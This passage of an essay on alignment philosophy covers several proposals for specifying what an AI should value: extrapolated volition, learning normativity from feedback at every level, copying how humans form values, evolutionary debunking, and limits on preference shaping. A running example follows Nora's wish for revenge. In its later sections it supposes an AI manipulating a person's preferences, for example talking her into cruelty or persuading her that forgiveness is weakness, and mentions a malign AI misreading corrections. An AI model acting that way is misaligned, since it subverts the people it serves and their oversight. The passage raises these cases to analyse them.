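Carlsmith himself replies that a person can still choose which procedure to trust. Nora can treat her possible selves as advisers and decide how far to follow each. If she learned that her improved self would be a monster, she could reject it. This makes the disagreement between procedures less threatening to Nora, but it limits what an AI can find out for her. The AI can show her where different procedures lead, but if the answer depends on a choice she hasn't made, it can't calculate that choice.

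Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, and he wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. Waiting is risky, but so is deferring to a procedure in the hope that all procedures agree. One of Carlsmith's readers points out that someone with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for by deferring, while someone with few mostly stands to gain.

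### Feedback at every level

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* starts with teaching, whereas extrapolation starts with a detailed model of a person's mind. Demski proposes that an AI learn correct behaviour roughly as children learn correct speech. Almost everyone learns to speak well, even though children hear plenty of mistakes, nobody can give them a complete set of rules, and fluent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. People can also recognise better writing than they can produce, so a learner could in principle surpass its teachers.

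The process takes as input any guidance people can offer, including examples of behaviour, labels such as "good" and "bad", rules of thumb, and comments on how the AI reasons. The AI treats none of this guidance as certain. It estimates which behaviour is correct and, at the same time, what each piece of feedback means and how far to trust it. It then judges what to do, and can revise that judgement in response to later feedback.

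For example, suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that an action was good. Nora labels it good, and her labels are right nine times in ten, so the probability rises to 90%. The AI later learns that Nora is careless just before lunch, when she gave this label, and that her labels at that hour are right only six times in ten. It should then lower the probability to 60%.

But the AI has to learn about Nora's reliability from something, and that evidence could be wrong as well. Demski describes a series of attempts to escape this problem, in which programmers write down the values, then have the AI learn them, then have it learn how to learn them. Each step helps, but leaves the programmers with a new learning method to specify. He proposes a single learner that accepts feedback at every level and applies what it learns at one level to the others, so that every level can be corrected.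 *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that a separate overseer could not itself be corrected.

Nora might label a plan "good" because it would embarrass Martin, and later tell the AI to ignore whatever she says when she is angry. A friend might add that anger sometimes alerts people to injustice and that calm people can be complacent. Each later comment changes how the AI should interpret the one before. The AI might conclude that it should help Nora prove the work was hers but not mock Martin, and still be unsure about telling his colleagues.

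Feedback that rules out one bad way of reasoning can also make similar ones more influential. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 40% to each of two similar manipulative ways of reasoning and 20% to a harmless one. If a person rules out the first, ordinary Bayesian updating rescales the other two to add up to 100%, which raises the second manipulative one to 67%. To avoid this, the AI has to learn what was wrong with the first and recognise the same fault in the second.

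### Whether the regress is harmless

An endless series of corrections can still lead to a definite answer. Suppose feedback about Nora's labels changes an estimate by 10 points, feedback about that feedback changes it by 5, and each further level changes it by half as much as the one before. The total change can never exceed 20 points, and the AI could stop after five levels because the remaining levels would add less than one point. Demski suggests that, in practice, people can similarly stop teaching once the AI is uncertain about human judgement in roughly the way they are.

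The corrections are not guaranteed to shrink, though. When Nora is calm, she might tell the AI to discount her angry judgements, and when she is angry, to discount her calm ones. The corrections could also settle on different results depending on where they began.

Suppose the AI considers two standards, "distrust anger" and "distrust calm", and each is acceptable only when judged by itself. The AI trusts the first 60% and the second 40%. In each round, it judges each standard by both standards, weighting each judgment by its trust in the standard used to make it. It then multiplies its trust in each standard by that standard's weighted approval and rescales the results to total 100%. Trust in the first standard rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If trust in the first standard had started at 40%, the AI would have come to trust the second instead. The process reaches an answer despite the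 regress, but the starting point determines which answer.

Demski's proposal faces the same difficulty as this toy example. In the discussion of *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he observes that how much the AI endorses a hypothesis can depend on how much it endorses that same hypothesis, and says it is unclear how to update such beliefs. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, warns that such a learner would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and that different self-examining processes might reach different conclusions about norms. Demski says the AI must begin in a benign state, since a malign AI could misread every correction.

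His first formal attempt used quantilizers, which choose at random among the best few percent of options from a source assumed to be safe, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. According to Jérémy's review, the attempt did not meet the requirement that the AI be able to reinterpret feedback.

The review also questions the comparison with language, because no single standard of good writing covers both newspapers and novels. Morality may be similar, since some communities regard retaliation as a duty and others as a vice. An AI could learn both sets of norms very well without learning which should apply to Nora.

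### Reproducing the process that forms human values

Quintin Pope suggests that developers have AIs form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values. On AXRP, he compares this with copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible image more accurately than a human copyist would, but it captures none of the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. The copyist captures some of both, which helps if they turn out to matter. Similarly, an AI that acquired its values as people do might share some human values that nobody had thought to specify.

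The inputs are a learning system that resembles the brain in relevant ways, reward signals that resemble innate human ones, and suitable experience. The computation is the training. The output is an AI with values of its own, whereas Yudkowsky's process produces a description of what people would want, which an AI must then be made to follow. Pope thinks a learning system can resemble the brain closely enough because language models, like brains, learn mostly by prediction and less from reward.

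However, the same learning rule can produce very different values if the innate rewards or the experiences differ. Reproducing only the process is like giving a second painter the same training and paints and hoping for the same picture, without the original to look at as a copyist would have.

The rule that described the dog learning about the clicker can also lead learners to value retaliation differently. Suppose three learners start with no attitude to retaliation and a learning rate of 0.2, and we leave later rewards out of the calculation. The first learner's innate circuitry gives it a reward of 1 when someone who hurt it suffers, so after ten retaliations it values retaliation at about 0.89. The second finds anyone's suffering unpleasant and gets a reward of −0.5, so after ten retaliations it values retaliation at about −0.45. The third has the same circuitry as the first but never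 retaliates, so the value it gives retaliation stays at 0. Brown and Young's maze agents also shared a learning rule but came to prefer different objects.

Developers would therefore have to choose the rewards and experiences as well as the learning rule. If they reproduced Nora's closely enough, the AI might value revenge and wish that it didn't. Pope suggests that such a wish might come from the way people encourage some preferences in one another and judge their own. Someone might happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but refuse one that would make them a worse person. An AI that nobody ever praised for being forgiving might come to want revenge without wishing that it didn't.

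A perfect reproduction of the human learning process, like a perfect simulation of Nora, would leave her conflict unresolved. The AI would also want revenge on whoever had wronged it, since human learning gives people a special concern for their own status and safety. Developers probably don't want an assistant with that concern, so they would have to leave out some of the process. Pope's argument gives them a good reason to study how human values form, which may reveal something their lists have missed, but it doesn't identify which parts of the process to copy.

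### Where a value's origin counts against it

One way to choose is to distrust values that come from an unreliable source. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values but doesn't track moral truth.

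Some of these arguments target only certain values, and Dale and Saad cite one about retribution. Perhaps ancestors who took revenge deterred people from attacking them again. This would explain why Nora feels that Martin deserves to suffer, whether or not her feeling is correct.

But her wish to be forgiving may have a similar origin. Dale and Saad also discuss Richard Joyce's argument that our moral values stem from an innate capacity that evolved because it helped people cooperate. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a value, it discredits her wish along with the desire. And if every value were discredited, nobody would have a basis for choosing a process, because preferring one process to another is itself a value judgement.

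The philosopher Sharon Street avoids part of this problem by holding that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's attitudes, so they are not independent of those attitudes. Evolution shaped the attitudes, but there was no independent truth that they could fail to match. Dale and Saad point out that origins can still matter on this view. Suppose the procedure would lead Nora to give up her belief that Martin deserves to suffer once she learned how people came to have such beliefs. Evidence about that history is then evidence against her belief. This depends on how Nora would respond to the history, and another person might respond differently.

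Debunking arguments can affect an indirect specification at several points. They might change people's preferences before the AI combines them, or change which procedures for combining preferences seem fair. They might also show that a rule about whose preferences count rests on prejudice, for example against digital minds. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI could take such reasoning too far. If it learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species because that favouritism grew out of tribal instincts, it might also discard people's special concern for friends and family.

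### When the AI is part of the process

Extrapolation and debunking both begin with the values a person already has. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with others and with technology. For example, people like a medical treatment more when a doctor tells them its survival rate than when the doctor tells them the equivalent death rate. Nora might give one answer if an AI asked how she would like to get back at Martin, and another if it asked how she would like to remember this year. Like the questions in Armstrong's procedure, the AI's question would help create her preference.

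Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Nora's desire to see Martin suffer and her wish to be forgiving may belong to different layers, and it isn't obvious which should prevail. Instead of always favouring one, Kanwal and Tran would limit how an AI may change a person over time. Two of their limits are

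$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time *t*, and $s_t$ is their situation and beliefs. $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers disagree, and γ can give later disagreement less weight. τ is everything that happens up to time *T*, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much the person would object to it based on their preferences at the end. The two ε terms set how much conflict and regret are acceptable.

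Suppose Nora's desire for revenge would lead her to retaliate 90% of the time, while her commitment to forgiveness would lead her to do so 10% of the time. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ is the difference, it starts at 0.8. An AI could reduce it to 0 by helping her let go of her anger, or equally well by persuading her that forgiveness is for weak people. Either way, Nora might fully endorse the change afterward. This is Carlsmith's brainwashing problem again, because the influence being judged also produces the preferences used to judge it.

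Kanwal and Tran recognise the danger and want further limits on manipulation and on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences. But very strict limits would make the AI useless. They discuss a rule by Carroll and colleagues that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences under consideration. They expect the rule would often lead the AI to do nothing.

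A less strict test is whether Nora would accept an influence both beforehand, knowing what it would do to her, and afterwards. Checking whether Martin took credit for her work would probably pass. So would waiting a week before acting, if she knows she tends to regret what she does in anger. Secretly talking her into cruelty would fail, because she would refuse it beforehand. By this test, a process has authority where it corrects a person's mistakes by their own standards, but not where it replaces those standards against their will.

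But a slaveholder who foresaw that the case against slavery would persuade him could refuse to hear it, and his refusal would stand under the test. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to include moral growth such as coming to reject slavery. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky has to count some influences that the person would have refused, and then explain why the case against slavery counts and the case for cruelty does not.
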